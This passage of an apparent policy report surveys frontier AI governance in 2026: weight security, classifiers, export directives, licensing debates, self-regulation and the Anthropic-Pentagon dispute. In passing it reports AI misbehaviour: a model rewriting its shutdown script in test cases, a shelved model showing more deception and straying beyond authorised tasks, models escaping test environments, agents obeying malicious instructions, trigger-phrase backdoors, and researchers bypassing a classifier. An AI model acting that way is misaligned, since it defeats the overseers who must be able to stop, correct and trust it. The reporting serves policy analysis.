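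| 5 | A top state agency on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

Early steps include keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer employees access to them. RAND judged that companies could not reach level 5 without years of work and help from national security agencies.

The table gives resources as human labour at 2024 prices, and AI has since made attacks cheaper. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity warns in Framework 3.0 that attackers can now run complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language. A gang with a level 2 budget may be able to do what once required a level 3 budget, so developers would have to strengthen their defences just to stay at the same level.

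Someone also has to make companies pay for this protection. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND report, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. In its strictest design for AI, developers register their models and a government body assigns each model to a risk tier. Officials then approve a security plan, inspect the premises and have their own hackers test the security. Penalties can go as far as suspending operations. Mitch and colleagues expect this design to give the best protection against foreign states and to cost the industry the most.

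They also recommend proportionality, meaning that requirements should fit a company's capacity as well as its risk. These aims can conflict, because a start-up of forty people may train a model as dangerous as a large company's, and a lighter rule would make the start-up an easier target for foreign intelligence services. For model weights, risk should probably decide the requirement, with public money or expertise making up for a company's lack of capacity.

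### Restricting what each user can do

A company can also give different users different access to the same model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

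Much of the difference comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to also block many requests that were probably harmless (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). As a result, a trick that gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only these probably harmless requests.

That margin burdens users. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99 percent of harmful requests while wrongly blocking 1 percent of the others. In a million requests, it stops 99 of the 100 harmful ones and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. Many of the blocked users would be security staff trying to repair their own software, which is why Anthropic gave some such staff Mythos 5.

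OpenAI took a similar approach with its GPT-5.6 series, matching the safeguards to the abilities of each of the three models. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), a classifier can pause a risky answer while a larger model reads the whole conversation, and repeated warnings lead to a review of the account.

### The sandbox and safeguards for agents

The standards committee's Framework 3.0 calls for governance that "runs alongside" (随行伴跑) a technology as it develops, and for regulatory sandboxes that are flexible, dynamic and controllable. A regulator can relax some duties inside a sandbox because a failure there affects few people, and tighten them when the product goes on general sale.

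This reasoning holds for a medical chatbot on trial in two clinics. It is weaker for the models that have already broken out of test environments and entered outside systems, because a small trial limits harm only if the system stays inside it. A sandbox for an advanced agent therefore needs strong technical isolation from the start, even though sandboxes are meant to reduce the requirements on developers.

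The Framework has an appendix on managing the risks of agents, and its main text groups their weaknesses under four headings. For the hypothetical agent that operates switches on a power grid, matching safeguards might look like this:

- *Identity and permissions.* The agent has its own account, which works at one substation and cannot grant itself more access.
- *Reasoning and planning.* An engineer approves any plan that would cut power to customers.
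- *Use of tools.* The agent can call only approved software, and a separate program checks what comes back.
- *Memory.* Staff inspect and clear its stored notes, so that an instruction planted on Monday cannot take effect on Friday.

The first of these could be enough for the parcel chatbot, which only looks up deliveries. Having an engineer approve each answer would cost more than the mistakes it would prevent.

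### The June 2026 executive order

The United States moved from assessing models to restricting them within ten days. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, two months after Anthropic announced that an earlier Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a graded system in three steps:

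1. Agencies test models' cyber abilities against a classified benchmark.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers of those models may give the government access for up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners", and may work with it to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before a model's release to partners, which may be well before its release to the public. The order does not limit the time between the two releases.

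Participation is voluntary, and section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could be too weak, because major developers could decline to take part or 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. It adds that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

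### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after releasing the two models, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the order's most likely legal basis. The Act lets the Commerce Department notify a company privately, by letter, that an activity needs an export licence. The department has often sent such letters about shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but it had never used one to cover every foreigner in the world. The law covers foreigners in America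 because it treats showing them controlled technology as a "deemed export".

The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the exploit, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

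If those results are right, the withdrawal removed almost none of the danger from the reported trick. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. A defender of the order could reply that officials had just learned of a way around one safeguard on an exceptionally capable hacking model, and could not know in three days whether there were others. That would justify a brief pause better than a long one.

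The choice of which users to restrict is harder to defend. An American criminal could use the bypass as easily as a foreign one, but the directive covered only foreigners because export law was the available tool. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Americans with bad intentions would have kept access to Fable 5 while hospitals in allied countries lost it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. It argues that a narrow bypass should not trigger the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt every new model in the industry. It adds that no developer can yet make a model that resists every such bypass.

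Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and a share of its computing power.

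### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described this as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. OpenAI said this process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

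In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the series, did not reach the company's "critical" level for cyber risk. It found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself. The government had not published its own standard, so outsiders could not tell what results the model would need before a wider release. The administration cleared a wider release on 8 July.

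### Does this amount to licensing?

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. By then the administration had completed its framework for frontier models but had not published it. Conner asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

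Conner had argued in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), that no single step creates a licence. But he argues that the government now sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets it early and determines when the public can have it. The treatment of Anthropic is also a warning to every other developer of what might happen if they refuse. The Center leans Democratic, but the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the order as establishing involuntary preapproval in practice.

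A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' AI model releases, but two people familiar with the matter said the government had begun to dictate who gets access (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

Section 3(c) helps the White House less than it seems to. It prevents officials from reading a licensing power into that section of the order, but it does not affect the powers Congress gave the Commerce Department in 2018. Lutnick's letter shows that Fable 5 literally needed a licence for 18 days. GPT-5.6 is a less clear case, because OpenAI agreed to the request and nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. The framework may be as voluntary as the order promises, but companies will read it with the events of June in mind.

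A conventional licensing law would at least give applicants published criteria, a deadline, reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal. Without these, a developer cannot tell whether officials are responding to its model or to the company. Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. The government could still act within hours, but officials would have to defend the decision afterwards.

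### Defence by country of origin

The June directive sorted users by nationality. Other American proposals sort models by the nationality of their makers.

Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, proposed CNAS's 72-hour deadline for assessing new Chinese models. The Commerce Department had then published only three such assessments, all weeks or months late. Remler also called for classified adversarial testing and for security guidance to cloud companies that host untrusted models. He would judge Chinese systems by their capabilities, whether or not American systems are more capable. Automated tests can run within the deadline, but a trial of how much a model helps novices in a laboratory takes far longer, so the early assessments would be least thorough on biology.

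Part of Remler's case would apply to any capable model with poor safeguards. He cites a finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Testers can measure this tendency without knowing where a model was made. Origin matters more to his argument about the Chinese state, because the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every Chinese organisation to assist intelligence work.

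In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party extended the argument to American customers. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares Chinese open-weight models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment. Congress received a warning about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and taxpayers later paid billions of dollars to remove it. The chairmen recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American open-weight models to compete with them.

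The committees' own evidence suggests that the comparison with Huawei is imperfect. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb pays Alibaba nothing and runs the models on servers in the United States, which the committees accept substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. DoorDash, the food delivery company, estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model would take six months, whereas replacing Huawei's equipment required years and billions of dollars. Replacing models might be harder if thousands of companies had to do it at once.

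The best argument for considering a model's origin is that tests cannot find every problem. The committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. A developer could train a model to write secure code except when a particular phrase appears, and a tester who never typed that phrase would see nothing wrong. When testing cannot rule out a back door, it is reasonable to ask who built the model and what their government could make them do.

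A model's country of origin is still a poor guide to how much harm a hidden fault could do. A back door in a program that summarises complaints about holiday flats could embarrass Airbnb, whereas one in an AI agent that helps run a power grid could cut off a city's electricity. Barring Chinese models from sensitive infrastructure but allowing them elsewhere would take into account both a model's origin and the harm it could do. Officials would also need a rule for models of mixed origin, because American companies retrain Chinese models and sell the results under their own names.

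Chinese critics object to the whole approach. Officials in Beijing regularly accuse Washington of overstretching the concept of national security to hold back Chinese industry. The standards committee's Framework 3.0 lists export controls by "individual countries" among the security risks to AI supply chains, alongside faulty chips and software back doors. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese industry experts who call the House inquiry politically driven and warn that it will raise costs for American companies and consumers.

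The point about cost is sound, since the committees themselves found that no American open-weight model matched the Chinese ones on price and performance. It is harder for Beijing to complain about stretching the concept of security. In 2023 China cited security when it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the American chipmaker Micron, but it published almost no evidence. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warns Chinese users about foreign AI products in much the same terms.

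### When the weights are public

Most of the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 depend on the company's servers or customer records, so they would no longer work if the weights were published.

| Safeguard | Model on the company's servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that blocks requests | Checks every request | Runs only if the person hosting the copy installs it |
| Account review and suspension | Stops a known abuser | There are no accounts |
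| Access for trusted partners only | Works while the weights stay secret | Anyone can download the file |
| Repair of a newly found bypass | One update covers every user | Old copies keep the fault |
| Withdrawal | Takes hours | Impossible |
| Refusals trained into the model | Users cannot change them | Retraining can remove them |

In Framework 3.0, the standards committee acknowledges two of these failures: users can strip out an open model's safety mechanisms, and no developer can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders struggle to audit their rules. Open weights help honest researchers inspect a model, but they also make its safety mechanisms easier for others to remove.

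This limits what the proposals on Chinese models can achieve. By the time the Commerce Department published an assessment on the third day, thousands of people might have copied the file. Security rules for cloud companies would do more, because most businesses rent computers from a few large providers, which could run classifiers on whatever models they host. A criminal group with its own machines would escape those rules, and the remaining protection would have to come from its targets and suppliers. A hospital can patch its software before someone finds the flaw, and a DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order.

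## What companies are expected to police themselves

An AI developer knows how it trained its model, what its unpublished tests found and what its customers use the model for. Governments know much less, so they leave much of the daily safety work to companies. Officials and executives call this self-regulation, but the term covers three arrangements that protect the public to very different degrees.

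| Arrangement | Why the company complies | What happens if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary limit | Conviction, reputation or customers | Critics complain |
| Limit under threat of law | A regulator might otherwise punish it or write stricter rules | The regulator can move from advice to orders |
| Legal duty that the company carries out and the state checks | A statute or regulation requires it | Fines, or suspension of the service |

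In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described a version of the legal duty they called "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes rules to fit its own business and the state approves and enforces them.

A voluntary practice can later become a legal requirement. A company that published a safety framework out of conviction in 2024 may have to publish one under Californian law in 2026, though a visitor to its website would see no difference. The change matters when safety becomes expensive, because a company can drop a limit that is only voluntary.

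### How China divides the work

The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 calls for government to supervise, companies to bear the main responsibility, industry to practice self-discipline, society to provide oversight, and countries to cooperate. According to CNR, government departments focus on rules, standards and monitoring, while companies build safety into every stage of a product from design to withdrawal. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance wants industry bodies to publish case collections, circulate incident notices and draft group standards that could later become national ones.

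The public's role is the vaguest. People can complain about a product, and under the Supreme People's Court's rule on deepfakes, a provider must act when a victim notifies it. But the public has no right to see a company's test results, which makes oversight hard.

Companies that bear "main responsibility" (主责) are not free to choose their own limits. Much of that responsibility is already law, including the security assessments and algorithm filings for public chatbots. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), describes the national system as a chain of filing, assessment and enforcement campaigns. In the first phase of one campaign, regulators acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the July 2026 bulletin of the law firm Merits & Tree. Companies that sign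 voluntary pledges under such a regulator have to consider possible enforcement as well as their reputations, so Chinese self-regulation consists mostly of legal duties and of promises influenced by those duties.

The Framework's chain of company self-assessment, outside verification and official spot checks also keeps the state involved. How much it catches depends on what the outside body does. Suppose that each check misses 30 percent of serious faults and that regulators sample 5 percent of products. If the outside body runs its own independent tests, the share of faults that gets through is:

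0.3 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.7) ≈ 0.087, or about 9 percent

If the outside body only reads the company's records, it misses every fault the company missed, and about 29 percent of faults get through. Li Yangchun, who helped write the Framework, called this step 核验 ("verification"), which could cover either method.

Most of the Framework is advice, but a company would be unwise to ignore it. In the state broadcaster's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company's conduct. He said companies should therefore make sure they comply before regulators check. He also expects customers to trust companies that follow it.

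This suits a fast-moving technology because officials can replace the guidance every year without passing a law, but companies have to guess which recommendations a regulator will insist on. The amount of guidance is also growing. In May 2026 the same standards committee issued ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications, another "principle-based and reference technical document", according to the World Internet Conference (2026).

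### What Chinese companies have promised

China's AI Industry Alliance dates from 2017 and includes most of the country's large technology companies. In May 2019 it circulated a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline, which was fairly general, as New America's *Translation* (2019) noted. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) are more concrete. Companies that sign promise to:

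- put a named leader and a specialist team in charge of safety, and set "realistic" risk baselines
- have experts attack each model in simulations before releasing or updating it, a practice called red-teaming
- protect training data and users' data
- test their infrastructure for security holes and prepare for incidents
- publish what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries
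- study the risks of new applications such as AI agents and robots, including "uncontrollable elements"

The first 17 companies to sign included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), along with state-owned China Mobile and an arm of China Telecom.

The state was heavily involved in this self-regulation. CAICT, which drafted the commitments, is a research institute under the industry ministry, and its president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the Alliance's secretary-general. The commitments had 22 signatories by January 2026. In July 2025, 18 companies had disclosed a total of 43 safety practices, an average of fewer than three each, although there were six commitments. No outside testing had confirmed these disclosures. CAICT described such testing as a future step that could ensure they were true.

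In July 2025 CAICT launched a successor text with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and others. The version that the Chinese security site Secrss reproduced adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and a promise to guard against the misuse of frontier AI in high-risk settings, but leaves out the earlier promise to study uncontrollable elements in agents. The drafters may have meant the general wording on frontier risks to cover this, but the promise became less explicit two months before the standards committee made human control a principle of its Framework.

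### The Seoul commitments and American safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. By September 2025, 20 companies had signed, including Zhipu. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strong similarities with the Chinese commitments, since both sets of companies promise red-teaming, openness about what their models can do, and an internal organisation for safety.

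The Seoul and Chinese commitments differ on what to do when safeguards fail. The Seoul signatories promised to define thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The Chinese signatories promised baselines and procedures for handling risk, but they did not promise to hold a model back. The Seoul text therefore comes closer to a red line, though neither text sets a penalty.

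The Seoul signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks, and the leading American developers now do. Most frameworks cover a few dangers, define levels of model capability for each, and tie safeguards to those levels. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "high" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical" needs them during development too. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" in much the same way.

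Companies can rewrite these documents. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it announces the change and keeps the overall risk from rising meaningfully. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026, reasoning that one company's pause would do little good while its competitors carried on.

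### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois legally require large frontier developers to have such frameworks. California and New York identify these developers partly by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 requires these companies to publish a framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and not punish whistleblowers. It does not specify how strict the framework must be, so a company can comply by promising very little. Because a company can break the law by breaking its own promise, a cautious legal department might advise it to promise less.

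New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the heaviest duties, that is 0.2 percent of revenue, while a fine under Article 5 of the EU AI Act can reach 7 percent.

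Illinois went further by requiring independent audits. Its law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and large developers will need an audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), identified this as the first such requirement in any state. An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, which a reader of the published framework could not.

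### OpenAI shelves a model

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

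The episode shows that a company's own standard can stop a commercially important product. But this was an easier case than some, because an agent that deceives its user is also a bad product. A model that was honest, obedient and very good at designing viruses would sell well until somebody misused it, so OpenAI's decision is weaker evidence that a company would withhold a model like that. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, so outsiders would have struggled to discover a model that passed when it should have failed.

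### Moonshot removes cyberattack material

Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the removal reversed about a sixth of the improvement, and the released model was still far more capable of hacking than the previous one.

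The method makes sense for a model whose weights are public, as this model's have been since November. An attacker can often remove a trained refusal with a little retraining, whereas to restore missing knowledge they must find the material and teach it to the model. But a model that can write and repair software has already learned much of what a hacker needs, which may be why the score fell so little.

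Moonshot was not among the first 17 companies to sign the Alliance's commitments. Signing is a poor predictor of whether a company will give up a capability it could have sold.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the American government's classified networks. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It wrote these two limits into its contracts and built safeguards into the models. Amodei argued that frontier AI was "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Fortune, *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026).

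In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the term, and it refused on 26 February. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the appeals court's opinion to follow the dispute from there. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude "presents a significant supply chain risk", and three days later his department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Under Secretary Emil Michael supplied most of the reasons. He wrote that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and weights, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports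 linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael doubted that the company could be relied on to keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

### Two rulings under two laws

The government had relied on two procurement laws, so the dispute went to two courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government had banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin begins her assessment of the government's justification for the ban by calling the record "slim".

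According to Fortune's *Judge* (2026), Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them, and had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its model. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explained that, under her ruling, the Pentagon may still reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but it may not use other powers to punish the company for refusing.

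The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took a different view under a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court had declined to suspend the exclusion during the case, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

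The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority decided that this requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." It also decided that the lack of a kill switch did not matter, because Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and the department cannot keep using old versions forever.

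Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She pointed out that "manipulate" appears in a list with words such as "sabotage", and argued that it covers only deliberate subversion and deceit, which a company does not commit by openly enforcing its contract. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her warning is hard to dismiss, because every AI developer shapes its models through training. On the majority's reading, any supplier that trains a model to refuse some military task could count as a supply chain risk, even if it announced the refusal before signing the contract. The majority found that the department excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views or its campaigning for regulation.

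### Where the dispute stands

Lin's ruling removed one designation, but the one under the 2018 law remains in force and keeps Claude out of the department's systems, including those contractors run for it. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was preparing in September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

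On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors", Vincent reported the following week.

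The petition was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose at a rehearing.

### Who may limit military use?

The government's supporters argue that decisions about war belong to people voters can remove. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a company embeds itself in military systems and then keeps "a private veto over lawful operations". The court's majority likewise held that the president and the secretary must balance the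 competing risks.

They also argue, on practical grounds, that a commander cannot plan around a tool that may refuse halfway through an operation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports from the opinion that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Government lawyers added that an AI model is too large and opaque for the department to inspect the way it inspects hardware, so the department has to trust the supplier.

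Anthropic's case starts with its contract. It did not hide its limits, and a supplier normally has the right to say what its product is unfit for. Its refusal also did not amount to a veto over military operations, since the Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI within hours. And a "lawful use" standard is a weak safeguard if the executive interprets the law for itself, particularly on surveillance, where legislators wrote many of the rules before software could search millions of people's records cheaply.

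Thayer is right that a company should not decide how a country fights. But that does not give the government a good reason to blacklist a supplier that refuses, when it can buy from another. More than 100 Google employees asked their company for similar limits in February, and if every leading developer adopted them, the Pentagon could no longer switch suppliers. Thayer's objection would then be much stronger, because a few companies could keep a lawful capability from an elected government.

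The dispute also shows why any private red line is hard to enforce. The company must be able to check whether customers respect the limit and impose a consequence if they don't. Anthropic could do both only while it kept some control over Claude, and the department treated that control as the danger. Since June a presidential memorandum has barred suppliers from keeping the ability to disable AI systems that American forces depend on. A supplier that disapproves of how the military uses its model can still protest or let the contract lapse, but it has lost the quickest way to enforce a limit.

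### Do companies know enough, and do they have reason to act?

The argument for self-regulation assumes that companies know the most about their technology and have reason to act on what they know, and that outsiders can check whether they have done so.

Developers know their models best, but they know much less about the places where people use them. The engineers who trained a model may not know how a particular hospital or power station fails. The hospital may know little about the model's training data or parameters, and CAICT observes that businesses in this position can only add filters afterwards. Large companies can also fail to get knowledge to the employees who need it. According to CAICT, safety staff usually work within one business unit and struggle to influence the others.

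The incentive to act is weakest for rare disasters. Suppose postponing a release would cost a company $200 million and prevent a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The delay would save society $1 billion on average. But if the company is worth $10 billion, its owners can lose no more than that, so their expected loss from the accident is only $100 million and releasing on schedule looks profitable.

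Reputation, the fear of new laws and investors all reduce this gap. Thorbecke (2026) suggests in *The AI arms race has a new front* that investors will not be pleased by products too dangerous to deploy. Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon could widen the gap, because a company that saw the consequences of Anthropic's limits might decide not to announce any.

### Can outsiders check?

Outsiders have had little safety documentation to read for most models. In her column on Chinese developers, Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026. Developers published a safety report with only 3.6 percent of them, or about 31.

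Company practice has improved recently. Tencent's 81-page report on its Hy4 model included independent testers' evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. Z.AI reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest model closed. These are large companies with international customers, so they may not be typical of developers that attract less attention.

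CAICT complains that testers in China have not agreed on methods, data or measures, so results from different laboratories cannot be compared. Until they can be, more reports will not help much. Companies also lack a shared channel for reporting flaws and incidents, so one may run into a problem that another has already fixed.

### The objection from safety engineering

Even a well-informed, honest company that welcomed inspectors would have to decide how much danger is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that companies should not make that decision.

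They start from Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and institutions that answer to the public should decide what to tolerate. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

Once society has settled on a limit, engineers can turn it into a requirement for a particular machine. Khlaaf and West give the example of safety integrity levels, which specify how often a protective system may fail when someone needs it:

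| Level | Permitted chance of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

Khlaaf and West find nothing comparable in AI companies' safety frameworks. The companies promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" but attach no number to the phrase. They also borrow engineering terms and change their meaning. A safety case normally shows that a system meets a target derived from society's tolerance for risk, but Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to help set the target. Khlaaf and West call this "safety revisionism" and fear that it will make untested systems look fit for military use. They think talk of an arms race with China encourages this revisionism by making ordinary caution seem dispensable.

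Another criticism of general tests is that a model's score on a set of puzzles is poor evidence that it can safely help to choose targets. Aviation regulators, by comparison, approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying "vehicles" in general. Outsiders may not find out that a model is unsafe for this use until too late, because companies keep the model secret and the military classifies how it is used.

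Test results from 2026 give a rough idea of how far AI safeguards are from these standards. In Concordia AI's tests, DeepSeek's model rewrote its shutdown script in 12 percent of the relevant cases even with guardrails. An emergency stop that failed that often would not reach level 1. Anthropic's repaired classifier blocks one known bypass more than 99 percent of the time, which would put it at about level 2 for that bypass alone. The comparison is rough because both figures come from tests.

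### What defenders of company frameworks can answer

Failure rates are useful for a part that wears out at random, such as a valve, but less useful for a safeguard against an attacker. An attacker looks for one request that gets through and then repeats it, so a safeguard that blocks 99 percent of test requests may block none of that attacker's. A general-purpose model also has no single setting for which anyone could certify it, and if its weights are open, whoever misuses it chooses the setting. Companies test for dangerous abilities partly because they cannot list every situation in advance.

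In April 2025, Khlaaf and West called many claims about such abilities speculative. That judgement is now out of date, at least for cyberattack, because models find software flaws in bulk and write code to exploit them.

The defenders' argument about who should decide has held up better. They can argue that no legislature has set a tolerable level of risk for frontier AI, and that a company that waited for a legislature to do so would have had no limits in the meantime. This is a good reason for companies to set thresholds now, but a much weaker one for letting them relax those thresholds whenever a competitor does.

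The objection also gives some support to both sides in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Khlaaf and West want military AI to meet proven standards of reliability, which supports the company's refusal to let Claude run autonomous weapons. They also think that technologists should not settle questions of life and death, which seems to support the Pentagon, although they want those questions settled by public deliberation rather than a cabinet secretary's order. Congress could meet both demands by writing a reliability standard for autonomous weapons into law.

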